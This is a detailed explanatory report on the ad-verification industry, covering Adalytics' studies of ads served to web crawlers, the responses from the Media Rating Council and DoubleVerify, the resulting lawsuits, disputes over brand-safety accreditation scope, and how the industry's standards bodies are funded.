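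The clearest example is healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. HTTP Archive received hundreds of thousands of its ads between 2022 and 2024 while crawling from Google's data centres. Adalytics gives counts for five versions of the ad, which total 138,979 impressions and would have cost about $695 at $5 per thousand. Although the sum is small, the failure is basic, because Google was serving ads to a bot that identified itself and ran on Google's own servers.

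The publisher tool from Integral Ad Science labelled as human 17 percent of visits by declared bots and 77 percent of visits by undeclared bots. Adalytics elsewhere attributes the 77 percent figure to URLScan's visits from 2019 to 2024. Some visits were labelled both human and bot. The 17 percent is harder to excuse, since a tool that compared every user agent with the public list would have caught all of those visits. The 77 percent concerns a disguised crawler, and Adalytics gives no matching figure for another vendor, so it can't be used to compare Integral Ad Science with its competitors.

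Correctly identifying a bot did not always stop the ad. In February 2023, the tool labelled URLScan a bot when it visited a quilting blog. The Trade Desk still bought space on the page to show an ad for the Grand Ole Opry, a Nashville music venue. The ad's code suggested that the advertiser was using Integral Ad Science's own filter for suspicious activity.

Some publishers showed that screening out declared bots is practical. Adalytics set an ordinary browser to use HTTP Archive's user agent and visited several news sites. Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* blocked it, while *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *USA Today* served it ads. The Arena Group, whose sites also blocked it, said bots made 25 to 30 percent of its page visits, and sometimes more than 40 percent. If other sites have similar traffic, a publisher that serves ads to all its bots has at least a third more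 page views to sell than one that blocks them. The Arena Group said a publisher that did this would lose its advertisers' trust.

Adalytics attached long caveats to these findings. It did not estimate how many ads go to bots overall or say who was at fault. A vendor might have identified a bot correctly and passed the verdict to a platform that ignored it. The traces in an ad's code can also be misleading, for example about who paid for the ad.

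Adalytics's most serious claim, that vendors had billed large advertisers for ads served to declared bots, has the least public support. At the start of its report, Adalytics wrote that the advertisers' log files and invoices "suggested" this. Some brands had reportedly paid a verification company millions of dollars for bot avoidance and then found that their ads had been served to that company's own crawler. The log files and invoices are confidential, so readers cannot check the billing claim, though they can check many of the findings about served ads against public records.

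### Why known bots make a good test

In a seeded test, the tester plants cases with known answers and counts how many the system catches. That gives the catch rate that auditors of bot detection normally lack. If every visit in a sample came from a bot, the calculation is simple:

catch rate = visits labelled as bots ÷ all visits

The publisher tool therefore caught 83 percent of the declared bots. Because these bots identified themselves, the vendor cannot argue that some of the visitors its tool missed may have been people.

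Adalytics used crawlers that were already running for other purposes instead of planting its own, so the vendors had no chance to prepare and the test covered years of ordinary operation. But Adalytics could not control how well each crawler was disguised, or vary one feature at a time to find out what a tool failed to detect.

The test also cannot measure false positives. The sample contains no people, so a tool that called every visitor a bot would score 100 percent. The result does not show how common bots are, or whether a vendor that catches HTTP Archive would catch malware on home computers. Most of the dispute that followed was about the most important limit, which is that a crawler's log can show that an ad loaded but not whether the vendor later subtracted the impression.

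Shailin Dhar, a fraud researcher, had run a truer seeded test in 2016. He bought a website that the ad exchanges had not flagged, filled it with stolen content and installed detection code from several verification vendors. He then bought visits from a seller of botnet traffic. In Dhar's account, which Adalytics quotes, Integral Ad Science recognised 17 percent of the bots and passed the rest as human. The seller told him that the vendor had been lucky and usually caught about 5 percent. A trade press account reports that one well-known vendor caught 14 percent and the others slightly more.

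Dhar's 17 percent is the share caught, whereas Adalytics' 17 percent is the share missed. Dhar bought traffic meant to pass as human, so his test was closer to real fraud. But it used a single website, and its results are too old to describe current products.

### The Media Rating Council's answer

The Media Rating Council replied on 11 April 2025 that its rules require vendors to filter out bot traffic after ads are delivered. The rules do not require blocking bots before the bid, which can tip off their operators, so serving an ad to HTTP Archive does not break them if the vendor later subtracts it from the count. The council added that its auditors check vendors against a bot list that includes the "PTST" entry.

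That answers the suggestion that accredited vendors had broken the rules, but it does not help an advertiser that bought a pre-bid filter to keep bots from receiving its ads.

The council then stressed that platforms, not vendors, decide whether to serve an ad. HUMAN gives its verdicts only to platforms, which may ignore them. DoubleVerify also sells to advertisers, who have to turn on its filter through their buying platform. The industry's standard format for bid requests recommends including the visitor's IP address and user agent but requires neither.

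This moves much of the responsibility to companies whose decisions about serving ads the council does not audit. Those companies could still have used the public list to screen out HTTP Archive.

The council suggested that platforms might have deliberately served many of the ads after a vendor marked the requests as invalid, so that the vendor could subtract them later. It thought this might explain "a large majority" of what Adalytics saw, but offered no data. DoubleVerify, which had reviewed its own records by then, gave different reasons.

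Several of the products that Adalytics named had never been audited. DoubleVerify and HUMAN were accredited for pre-bid detection in certain formats, but Integral Ad Science was not and planned to submit its pre-bid product for audit during 2025. The council had not accredited Integral Ad Science's publisher tool, which produced the 17 and 77 percent figures. It also had not accredited DoubleVerify's publisher tools or Scibids, a DoubleVerify product that uses AI to choose which ad space to buy.

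The study's most striking numbers therefore show that a company can hold accreditation for one service while another of its products misses bots on a list that the accredited service has to apply, but not that an accredited product failed.

The council acknowledged that it had not tested the individual examples and could not say whether accredited vendors had caught all the disguised visits. It believed the vendors probably had records of how they had classified each impression, and encouraged them to share those records with clients and perhaps the public. It also planned to add some of Adalytics' observations to its required testing.

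The council's auditors already inspect the vendors' code and live data, so the council could have asked them to look up the examples and published a count without revealing any detection methods. Instead, it left the criticized companies to report on themselves.

The council also complained that Adalytics had not asked it to clarify its rules and had never submitted to an audit. But it said it had used Adalytics' posts to challenge its own requirements, and it regarded that effect as positive.

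### DoubleVerify's 115 examples

DoubleVerify (2025) had published its own answer on 7 April, after looking up the 115 examples of ads served to bots in the report.

| What DoubleVerify says it found | Examples |
|---|---|
| No sign that DoubleVerify had measured the ad | 62 |
| Impressions matched to its records, all marked invalid after delivery | 43 |
| Records too old for DoubleVerify to have kept | 10 |

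DoubleVerify's statement that it detected every "eligible" impression therefore covers 43 examples, or 37 percent of the total. That is still a good result, because if the 43 were typical, a service that missed 7 percent of such visits would have had less than a 5 percent chance of detecting all of them. But DoubleVerify did the checking itself and did not include the underlying records in its post.

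DoubleVerify's best argument concerns URLScan, which accounted for over 90 percent of the examples. URLScan's chief executive told the company that the scanner does not identify itself because "that would defeat the purpose of the tool." According to DoubleVerify, every example with DoubleVerify's name in the ad's code involved URLScan. If so, those examples are almost no evidence of how DoubleVerify handles declared bots. The trade publication AdExchanger had reported that URLScan's crawlers typically identify themselves, but later corrected its article.

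This objection does not affect the evidence from HTTP Archive, including the healthcare.gov ads. DoubleVerify's own records also complicate its accusation that Adalytics blurred the two classes of invalid traffic. DoubleVerify had classified nearly 80 percent of the matched examples as general invalid traffic (GIVT), although it argued that URLScan behaves more like sophisticated invalid traffic.

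DoubleVerify also disputed the meaning of the "charge" labels. A buying platform had written that code, and in at least one case the advertiser had neither switched on nor paid for DoubleVerify's pre-bid filter. The labels therefore do not reliably show who was paying for protection.

DoubleVerify said the bots received ads in the 2024 examples because these came from test campaigns or from campaigns with pre-bid filtering off. In nine examples, the buying platform did not support filtering by user agent or had not activated it. DoubleVerify did not say how many examples came from live campaigns with its filter fully working, the number that would matter most to a paying customer.

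The company instead published general figures, saying that declared bots and known data centres produce well under 1 percent of programmatic impressions and that its pre-bid filter reduces the share from known bots to below 0.03 percent. The reduction ranges from 75 to 98 percent, depending on the client's settings. DoubleVerify also ran new tests after the report appeared and said it had caught all traffic from known bots after the ads were delivered. That is plausible, since the task is to match visitors to a list, but the vendor was again assessing its own product.

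DoubleVerify argued that its main value lies in catching disguised bots, and its figures support that. If obvious bots make up less than 1 percent of impressions, an advertiser spending $100 million would lose less than $1 million to them without any filter. A brand that pays several million dollars a year for bot avoidance therefore gets its money's worth only if most of the value comes from detecting disguised bots. The declared-bot test does not measure how well the product detects them.

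### Who held the missing records

Neither rebuttal denied that ads had reached HTTP Archive. The remaining disagreements were about what happened before and after the ads were served, and the evidence was spread among companies with no duty to publish it.

| Question | Record that would answer it | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Did a bot receive the ad? | The crawler's log | Logs from two of the three crawlers |
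| Did the vendor recognise the bot? | The vendor's classification | DoubleVerify's summary of its own check |
| Why did the platform serve the ad? | The platform's bidding records | Nothing |
| Did the advertiser pay? | The invoice and any later credit | Adalytics' description of confidential invoices |

Neither Adalytics nor DoubleVerify established whether advertisers had paid for the bots in Adalytics's examples. Adalytics later told the court that its report "never states or implies" that DoubleVerify's customers were billed for specific ads. DoubleVerify removes bots from the counts it gives advertisers, but those counts do not show what sellers later billed.

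The case against the pre-bid products is stronger than the case about billing. Advertisers bought a filter that could work only if their buying platform looked up the right information and acted on the verdict. According to industry guidance that Adalytics quotes, fees for pre-bid targeting apply only to winning bids. On those terms, an advertiser would pay for the filter when a bot got through and was served an ad, but not when the filter stopped the bot. DoubleVerify says its pre-bid products also provide other services, such as checks on the content around an ad, so customers may have received value even when a bot got through.

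An MRC audit could not have settled the argument, even if published in full, because it covers only the vendor's classifications. A complete check would have to promptly follow the same impression through all four records, since DoubleVerify had already deleted its data for ten of the examples.

### DoubleVerify v. Adalytics

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in federal court in Maryland in May 2025. It accused Adalytics of publishing false claims with "actual malice", according to ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025). In American defamation law, that means knowing a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. DoubleVerify asked for a jury trial but did not specify an amount of damages, as MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Sues Adalytics, Jury Trial Demanded* reports.

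DoubleVerify's central allegation was that Adalytics had ignored post-serve filtration and so gave readers the impression that DoubleVerify's customers routinely pay for bots. Adalytics asked the judge to dismiss the case. It called the suit a "textbook effort by a large corporation" to shut down protected criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang allowed most of the case to proceed. At this stage a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so Chuang did not decide whether the report was accurate. Tushnet describes his reasoning in detail in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*.

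| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| False advertising | Proceeds |
| Defamation | Proceeds |
| Injurious falsehood (a damaging false statement about a business or its products) | Proceeds |
| Unfair competition | Proceeds |
| Tortious interference (wrongly disrupting a business relationship) | Dismissed, but DoubleVerify may try again |

The false-advertising claim depended on whether the report could count as commercial promotion, which has less legal protection than other speech. Chuang observed that the report "reads more like an analysis of other products" than a sales pitch. But Chuang let the claim proceed because Adalytics sells a competing service and its website said in February 2025 that it published research partly to attract new clients. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* explains that, to win, DoubleVerify will have to present evidence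 that Adalytics published the report to promote its own business.

The defamation claim concerns what the report implied. DoubleVerify did not allege that most of the statements it challenged were literally false, and it conceded that its pre-bid filter misses some bots. Under Maryland law, a writer can be liable for an implication drawn from true facts, but only if the wording suggests that the writer intends or endorses it. Chuang pointed to the sentence about log files and invoices, which a reader could take to include DoubleVerify, and to the claim that an ad's code could reveal whether a brand had paid for bot avoidance.

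Adalytics' caveats did not protect it at this stage. It disclaimed any view on fault, intent or the scale of the problem, but did not specifically reject the implication that DoubleVerify's filter was ineffective and its customers were paying for bots. Adalytics acknowledged that some brands might not have been charged, but said in the same sentence that advertisers' data suggested some had been.

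Adalytics also argued that its statements were protected as scientific opinion. American courts are generally reluctant to decide scientific disputes in journals, where other researchers can respond. The cases Adalytics cited involved articles in peer-reviewed journals, and Chuang declined to extend that protection to a report on a company's own website, even one that used technical methods.

To show actual malice, DoubleVerify cited an article it had published two months before the report, which it said had put Adalytics on notice. It also alleged that Adalytics had sent a draft to news outlets without asking DoubleVerify for comment. Chuang found these allegations sufficient, though not "overly compelling". He was also somewhat sceptical of the argument about customers who do not use the pre-bid filter, because DoubleVerify had not alleged that there were many of them.

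Adalytics could have avoided some of this with little effort by asking DoubleVerify to look up the examples before publication and stating prominently that vendors may subtract served ads before anyone pays. Neither step would have changed what the crawlers recorded. Adalytics' commercial interest would have been harder to remove, and the company has continued to expand its auditing business. In September 2026, BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 advertising platforms, began offering Adalytics' audits to its supply partners for free, according to *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026).

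The lawsuit may eventually produce the evidence that the public argument lacked. If it reaches the document exchange stage, each side can demand relevant records from the other, including DoubleVerify's classifications and the invoices behind Adalytics' claim, though much of that material could remain under seal. There appears to have been no later ruling on the claims as of early December 2026.

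### The investors' suits

Investors also brought two cases against DoubleVerify or its leadership. A class action against the company and two of its officers began on 22 May 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. It ended without a ruling on whether customers had paid for bots. DoubleVerify's *DV 2025 Annual Report* states that the lead plaintiffs dropped the case on 22 December 2025 without prejudice, so they could file it again.

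Shareholder Susana Kaszirer had filed a derivative suit on 9 December, according to PPC Land's *doubleverify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*. In such a suit, a shareholder sues a company's leaders on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Kaszirer accused DoubleVerify's executives and directors of hiding the damage to its business as advertisers moved their spending to closed platforms such as Meta's. She also alleged that the company had "overbilled its customers" for ads served to declared bots.

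That allegation adds little to the evidence about billing. The complaint cites Adalytics' report and the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of it, and describes the bots in wording close to Adalytics' own. The case centres on three falls in DoubleVerify's share price, of 21, 39 and 36 percent, which all came before Adalytics published. DoubleVerify had attributed all three to weaker customer spending, and the last also to the shift towards closed platforms.

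The report prompted Senator Mark Warner to raise the overcharging allegations with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Warner and Senator Chuck Schumer had written to the commission about ad fraud in 2016, saying "it remains to be seen whether voluntary, market-based oversight is sufficient".

Nielsen completed its purchase of DoubleVerify in early December 2026, according to afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026). Shareholders who are bought out in a merger usually lose the right to continue a derivative suit, so Kaszirer's case may end without a decision on the billing claim. Shareholders also filed two complaints and sent fourteen demand letters over the merger, but secwatch.observer's *DoubleVerify supplements merger proxy with antitrust clearances and stockholder litigation* (2026) indicates that these concerned the information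 they had received about the deal.

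## Accreditations that were read too broadly

The Integral Ad Science tool that mistook declared bots for people in Adalytics' 2025 study had no Media Rating Council accreditation, although other products from the same company did. Buyers and critics also misjudged what accreditation covered in two disputes over brand safety, the practice of keeping ads away from content that could damage an advertiser's reputation. The first concerned YouTube ads that ran on other companies' websites. The second concerned ads on a website that verification vendors had labelled "brand safe" although it was known to host child sexual abuse material.

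### YouTube ads on other websites

Google can show ads from a YouTube campaign on Google Video Partners, a network of tens of thousands of outside websites and apps. In June 2023 Adalytics alleged that Google had misled advertisers about these placements for years. The advertisers had bought TrueView ads, which are supposed to play within a video and be skippable. According to Digiday's *The Media Rating Council is angling for better clarity*, Adalytics claimed that billions of dollars had gone to small, muted or autoplaying players on partner sites, some of them outside any video.

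Google published a rebuttal on the same day. In a July update to *Transparency and brand safety on Google Video Partners*, Renaud (2023) accused Adalytics of sampling and confirmation bias. He also wrote that the Media Rating Council had accredited Google's viewability measurement and its defences against invalid traffic. He added that DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Moat offered "independent, third-party verification" of both on partner sites.

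These accreditations did not address the complaint. Google's viewability and invalid-traffic figures could both be correct for an ad that a real person saw in a puzzle app, even if the advertiser thought it was paying for YouTube.

Ron Pinelli, the council's head of digital standards, then described in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council* a much narrower scope of accreditation than a casual reader would have assumed.

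| Subject | What the council had accredited in 2023 | What a reader could assume |
|---|---|---|
| Google's brand-safety controls | YouTube only, excluding live streams, YouTube Kids and the masthead (the large ad on the home page) | Every ad in a YouTube campaign |
| Brand safety on partner sites | Nothing | The same protection as on YouTube |
| Outside vendors' brand-safety checks on Google | Nothing | An accredited second opinion |
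| Outside vendors' reports of Google's viewability data | Moat and DoubleVerify, for YouTube only; the audit of Integral Ad Science had not begun | Independent measurement on YouTube and partner sites |
| Google's own TrueView counts on partner sites | Ads within videos, as shown in one Google Ads report | All formats, including the muted players Adalytics described |

Pinelli also disagreed with Google about the word "independent". The vendors calculated their figures from data that Google had collected and passed to them through Ads Data Hub. The council did not consider this to be direct independent measurement. If Google's data described a placement wrongly, a vendor could process the data correctly and still repeat the error.

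Sources at Google told Digiday that the company had never claimed the council accredited outside vendors' measurement on partner sites. Renaud's wording is consistent with that, but he mentioned the vendors' verification right after the council's accreditation, so a reader could easily connect the two.

The Media Rating Council has since accredited more of Google's counts on partner sites, including impressions and viewability for several formats, but brand safety on those sites remains outside the scope of accreditation. In January 2026 the council accredited an outside vendor, Zefr, to label YouTube videos for brand safety, and excluded partner videos in the first sentence of its letter (Media Rating Council, 2026).

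### Ads beside abuse material

Adalytics published its report on child sexual abuse material on 7 February 2025. The company had been studying US government ads served to bots when it found an ad for the Department of Homeland Security on a page containing such material. The page was on one of two related image-sharing sites. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of this material in the United States, had notified one of the sites dozens of times between 2021 and 2023. Ads for PepsiCo, Starbucks, Honda and other large brands had also appeared on the sites.

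Some advertisers checked their own records. In AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*, one marketer and one agency buyer said their ads had run on the sites in 2022 and 2023, some next to graphic content. DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science had marked each of these impressions "brand safe" or "brand suitable". In Digiday's *Amazon, Google and verification vendors among ad tech cohort under fire*, an agency executive said pre-bid checks had covered 75 percent of the agency's impressions on the sites and post-delivery checks had covered all of them.

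The evidence has gaps. Marketing Brew's *Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report* (2025) notes that Adalytics cautioned that a vendor's code in an ad does not prove the advertiser was using it for brand safety. Advertisers often had data only for the whole site, so they couldn't count how many ads ran beside illegal images. MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report* adds that Adalytics did not establish how many of the ads reached people rather than bots. The buyers' records are good evidence that vendors approved the sites, but weaker evidence of how much money the sites received.

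### The senators' letter

On the day of the report, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the heads of the Media Rating Council, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), the two vendors, Google and Amazon. In the letter to the council, published by the U.S. Senate (2025), they cited three duties from its 2018 brand-safety supplement:

- Vendors should check sources against industry and local lists of known illegal entities, and keep re-evaluating them.
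- Vendors seeking accreditation must show auditors how they vet sources, where this applies.
- Vendors that find illegal sources missing from those lists should routinely report them to legal authorities, oversight bodies and the industry.

The senators asked whether the council would review the two vendors' accreditation and how many vendors had lost accreditation for breaking the council's standards. They also asked how the council dealt with vendors that misrepresented their status, and whether vendors could keep their fees for measuring ads on illegal sites. They gave the council a week to answer. The public record of revocations suggests that very few digital verification vendors, possibly none, had lost accreditation for breaking the standards.

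The senators also accused vendors of pointing to their accreditation "to evade scrutiny for their failures". Their letter cites a DoubleVerify post and an article about an earlier Adalytics report in its footnotes, but quotes neither. Google's response in 2023 is a clearer example of a company using an accreditation to answer criticism. The senators cited Digiday's article on that dispute to support another complaint, that the council had not made its scope clear.

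The senators may have misread the scope themselves. Four months earlier, the Media Rating Council (2024) had described Integral Ad Science's accreditation as covering "property-level" ad verification in English on websites. Property-level verification classifies a site or page from its text and does not examine images, video or sound. DoubleVerify's accreditation was also at property level. In a letter that June, the Media Rating Council (2025) listed the standards DoubleVerify met, which included ad-verification guidelines from 2012 but not the 2018 supplement. The vendors' accredited services therefore classified image-sharing sites without examining the images.

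That limit explains why a vendor could miss an illegal picture, but not why it would approve a site that had appeared in the National Center's public reports for years. Checking a domain against a list requires no image analysis. A match still requires judgement, because a notification shows that a site hosted illegal material, not that the whole site is criminal. But many advertisers would want to avoid a site that had received dozens of notifications.

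### Who replied

The council had issued no formal response to the senators by mid-February, according to Digiday, and it does not appear to have publicly answered their question about revocations since, though it may have replied privately. By contrast, it publicly rebutted the bot study within two weeks, in April 2025, and defended its bot-filtering rules. Its chief executive, George Ivie, told MediaPost at the time that "Adalytics has issued many reports and we've never issued a statement."

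DoubleVerify first stressed that the sites accounted for only 0.000047 percent of the ads it measured, or about one in 2.1 million, and said that most of those had appeared beside neutral content. The percentage depends mainly on the size of DoubleVerify's business. At that rate, a company that measured a trillion ads would have found 470,000 on the sites. DoubleVerify also said its technology had kept tens of thousands of ads off the site in the previous 30 days, so at least some customers' settings already excluded it.

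The company then blocked the sites for its customers and created a "highly illicit" category using three years of the National Center's data. It also offered all customers reports showing the exact page where each ad ran, which it had previously provided only on request, according to AdExchanger's *DoubleVerify touts its Rockerbox deal but shares slide on a disappointing Q4*.

Integral Ad Science said it had answered the senators, and it described its changes in *IAS Unwavering Commitment to Foster a Safe Digital Advertising Ecosystem*. It compared five years of the National Center's reports with its own block lists, found that they already covered more than 350 of the sites, and began adding others to a list that applies to every campaign. It also began using lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that identifies abuse material online. The company made these comparisons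 within weeks, which suggests it could have made them earlier.

Its page-level reports address less of the problem. By default, customers receive them for content the company labels unsafe or unsuitable, so an ad on a page wrongly labelled safe would not appear.

The buyers who spoke to AdExchanger believed that Amazon's and Google's systems had served most of the ads. Amazon said it regretted the placements and had blocked the sites. Google said it had terminated both sites' accounts.

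### Restricting the words "brand safety"

The council made its main change eight months after the letter. In *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*, Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues (2025) acknowledged "confusion in the marketplace" about the two kinds of accreditation. They announced that vendors accredited only at property level could no longer call those services "brand safety" in product names, metric names or marketing. Only vendors accredited for content-level brand safety, which includes images, video and sound, may use the term.

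Property-level vendors must now tell customers that they do not examine images, video or sound. They must also disclose how often they revisit pages, how much error to expect and when they apply a site's overall rating to a page they have not classified. After a grace period ending on 18 April 2026, the council would stop accrediting any vendor that still used the term, until it complied.

The policy does not require anyone to examine images. Few vendors had volunteered for content-level audits since 2018, and the council said only that it would discuss making them compulsory with its board. PPC Land's *MRC restricts property level ad verification from brand safety claims* attributes the seven-year delay in enforcing the distinction to the 2018 rules being voluntary. Vendors may still sell property-level services as "brand suitability", and buyers who missed the old distinction could easily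 miss the difference between that label and "brand safety".

The council was slow to update its own paperwork. On 13 April 2026, five days before the grace period ended, the Media Rating Council (2026) renewed DoubleVerify's accreditation, again at property level. The attached list of approved metrics still included "Brand Safety Floor Blocks" and "Brand Safe Ads", names that the council's policy would soon forbid, although DoubleVerify had a few days left to rename them.

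### Documents, marketing and buyers

Poor disclosure did the most damage in the YouTube case. The council's website listed Google as accredited for "YouTube Brand Safety" and did not mention partner sites, because Pinelli thought their exclusion was implied. The details were in an accreditation letter that Google was allowed but not required to share. By May 2024 a Google help page explicitly excluded partner sites, but advertisers had to know to look for it. Even a published letter can be hard to use. DoubleVerify's letter lists more than 200 metrics and does not explain that "property level" leaves out images.

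Companies' marketing made the problem worse. In *YouTube achieves MRC brand safety milestone*, its announcement of the first accreditation in 2021, Google promised to remain at least 99 percent effective and put the exclusions in a closing note. It also quoted Marc Pritchard of Procter & Gamble, whose demands had helped spread TAG's seal. A year later, the council's chief executive, Ivie, contributed to the publicity himself when *YouTube receives brand safety distinction for second year* (Wolinsky, 2022) quoted him congratulating Google.

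In a later announcement, Google said the accreditation certified that all three of its content settings "deliver brand-safe ad placements". The Media Rating Council (2026) describes the same accreditation as covering YouTube's "processes and controls" and a published error rate, which is useful only because some ads do run beside unsafe videos. Social Media Today made the opposite mistake of understating the council's audits. It told readers that the council audits documented systems and does not test them in action, but the council's audit methods include tests in live systems.

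Buyers share some of the blame. Integral Ad Science had offered a filter for unmoderated user-uploaded content since 2023, but only about 1,100 campaigns used it in 2024. Large advertisers and agencies also had the staff to ask for an accreditation letter. But careful reading would not have protected the agency whose impressions on the image-sharing sites had mostly gone through pre-bid checks. Its reports labelled the sites "brand safe", and it had little reason to suspect that the vendor's accredited method ignored pictures.

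### The council's defence

The council maintains that it states its scope publicly. Pinelli said the council had no objection to disclosing what its audits cover. In its 2025 policy, the council says that its website and letters distinguish property-level from content-level services, and it attributes the confusion to the way the market presents those services, "despite MRC's efforts to clarify otherwise". In its defence, an organisation with annual revenue of about $3 million cannot check every sales presentation by every company it accredits.

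The claim about disclosure was weak in 2023, when Pinelli conceded that "we need to be more explicit about what these include and exclude", but it is stronger now. The Media Rating Council began considering a public list of its letters in summer 2023, and by April 2026 it had published letters for all accredited services. Its *Digital Platforms Accreditation Status* (2026) also sets out brand safety and other areas by platform and ad type, so a buyer can see that YouTube and its partner sites are separate entries.

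However, the letters have not always clearly distinguished between the two services. In September 2025, three weeks before the new policy, the Media Rating Council (2025) accredited the company Protected Media for property-level verification. The letter certified that the service complied with the 2018 supplement, whose title includes "Enhanced Content Level Context and Brand Safety". A buyer who read the letter carefully could reasonably have concluded that Protected Media examined images.

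Scope can also change between letters. DoubleVerify's 2025 letter covered its reporting of Google's data for YouTube and partner-site placements, while the 2026 letter names only YouTube. An advertiser still relying on the 2025 letter could be wrong about what the accreditation covers in 2026.

The argument about policing holds for private sales talks but not for the council's own documents. The council approves each metric by name, so it could have refused the name "Brand Safe Ads" for a property-level service without monitoring the market. The disclosures it introduced in 2025 are a better remedy than more letters, because vendors must include them in the reports that buyers already use.

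It is unclear whether the council has withdrawn accreditation from anyone under the new policy. In June 2026 it renewed the accreditation of Integral Ad Science's main measurement service "excluding Ad verification" and did not explain the exclusion. The company may have withdrawn that part, or the council may have withheld approval. That same month, the company's website still listed property-level ad verification among its accredited products.

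## Who pays whom in ad verification

Companies that seek approval from the Media Rating Council (MRC) or the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) pay for the checking, while their customers and competitors help fund the two bodies. Critics conclude that the system favours whoever pays. Most of the payments are easy to document, but there is much less evidence that anyone has acted on the reason they give to bend a standard, an audit or a report.

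### The payments and the seats

| Who pays | Who receives the money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement services | Accounting firms that the MRC selects | Yearly audits |
| Media companies, platforms, agencies and advertisers | MRC | Dues, with one board vote per membership |
| Outsiders who want to help write standards | MRC | $5,000 a year |
| Companies that buy, sell or handle ads | TAG | Dues, which include certification |
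| Companies that want an audited TAG seal | Audit firms they choose themselves | A lighter review |
| Platforms, publishers, agencies and brands | Trade associations | Dues and sponsorship |
| Advertisers | Verification vendors | Fees based on the number of ads |
| Publishers and platforms | The same vendors | Contracts, with minimum payments in DoubleVerify's case |

Google, Amazon and Meta are members of the Media Rating Council and also have services that it audits, according to Barrett Media. They vote on other companies' services but take no part in deliberations about their own. The council's chart of digital platforms covers ad products from Google and Amazon, and its list of services under audit includes a Meta system for judging brand suitability.

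The critics' fullest account of these ties is a July 2026 explainer on Google, Meta and Amazon by the advocacy group Check My Ads. It argues that these companies act as "a third informal layer" of governance. They join and fund the trade associations, which founded TAG and have a voice in the council. As evidence, Check My Ads cites Google's list of the organisations it contributes substantially to and Meta's list of the associations it belongs to.

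Check My Ads is a party to the argument. It ends its explainer by urging readers to stop paying "the TAG tax", and MediaPost's *He Said, She Said, Bot Said* reports that the group accused DoubleVerify's lawyers of trying to silence its questions. But other sources confirm much of its map. The advertisers' association (ANA), the agencies' association (4A's) and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) founded TAG. TV Technology's *MRC Issues Draft Version of Outcomes and Data Quality Standards* reports that all three also advised the council on a standard for measuring the results of advertising. The IAB says its more than 700 members include the technology firms that sell and deliver online ads.

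The council's chief executive, George Ivie, told Congress in 2009 that dues were its only revenue, and Barrett Media says the same of the council today. The explainer therefore goes too far when it says that none of the standards bodies is funded by membership fees alone. The council's 2024 revenue of $3.17 million, spread over about 170 board seats, comes to roughly $18,600 a seat. A company with five seats would supply about 3 percent of the budget, so the council could survive losing any one platform. TAG does not publish its dues, so outsiders cannot make the same estimate for it.

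Check My Ads also says that companies without certification or membership generally cannot help write standards. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Standard Setting Process Participation Policy* (2024) lets outsiders take part for $5,000 a year, but bars journalists and financial investors. The fee does not apply to members, the accounting firms or services under audit, so an independent researcher would have to pay to work on a draft while the companies it will govern would not. Anyone can respond once the council publishes a draft for comment, but by then the working group has settled most of the text.

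Another of the group's examples is the ANA's 2023 template for contracts between advertisers and their agencies. According to Check My Ads, the template requires the agencies' suppliers to hold TAG's anti-fraud and brand-safety seals, and either to have MRC accreditation or to follow the MRC's guidelines. The ANA, which helped found TAG, is thus telling its members to demand TAG's seals. The requirement probably burdens small suppliers most. Advertisers kept buying from Google after it let its seals lapse in 2026, but a new selling platform without the seals could lose an agency's business.

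### Influence over the rules

A platform or vendor in a working group can argue for a definition or an exemption that suits its own product. The rule that leaves pre-bid blocking of bots optional, for example, is convenient for companies that earn money from each ad served. The council's technical reason for the rule is that blocking can teach bot operators how to avoid detection. Participants must keep the discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot learn who argued for the rule or whether anyone opposed it. Check My Ads does not name any standard that changed at a funder's request.

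A recent case suggests that the platforms do not control the agenda, because a buyer was able to start work on rules that the largest sellers may dislike. MediaPost's *Ad Industry Pushes Standards for Transparency* reports that OMD, a large media-buying agency, approached the council about making ad auctions more transparent, and the council drafted a standard. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, it says Meta and Amazon joined the working group and Google declined. But because the standard is voluntary, Google can ignore it, which is easier than rewriting it would have been.

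The council's main protection against capture is that buyers and sellers sit on the same committees and want different things. The ANA says one purpose of its own group of media executives is "leveling the playing field with the sell side" (ANA, *The Media & Measurement Leadership Council*). For the ANA's advertisers, the council was a way to check sellers that had previously assessed themselves. After Facebook and YouTube agreed to MRC audits, the ANA publicly pressed Amazon, Twitter and others to accept them too (Next TV, *ANA Calls on Amazon, Twitter, Others to Allow MRC Audits*). In an ANA poll, 89 percent of members viewed Facebook's and YouTube's decision positively.

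Buyers and sellers may not have equal power. The by-laws that Ivie gave Congress sort voting members into seventeen groups. Thirteen consist of media owners or their trade associations, and only two, advertisers and agencies, are clearly buyers. The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of votes, and individual votes are secret. But if sellers hold a majority, they would be more likely to act on an error that costs them money, as Nielsen's undercount did, than on a failure to detect bots.

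The council's code of conduct also defines conflicts of interest narrowly. Common ownership, joint marketing and lawsuits count as conflicts, but routine contract negotiations and being the vendor's customer do not. An agency that relies on DoubleVerify's reports can therefore vote on DoubleVerify. A stricter rule would leave few people to vote, since companies join the council because they use these measurements.

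### Paying the auditor

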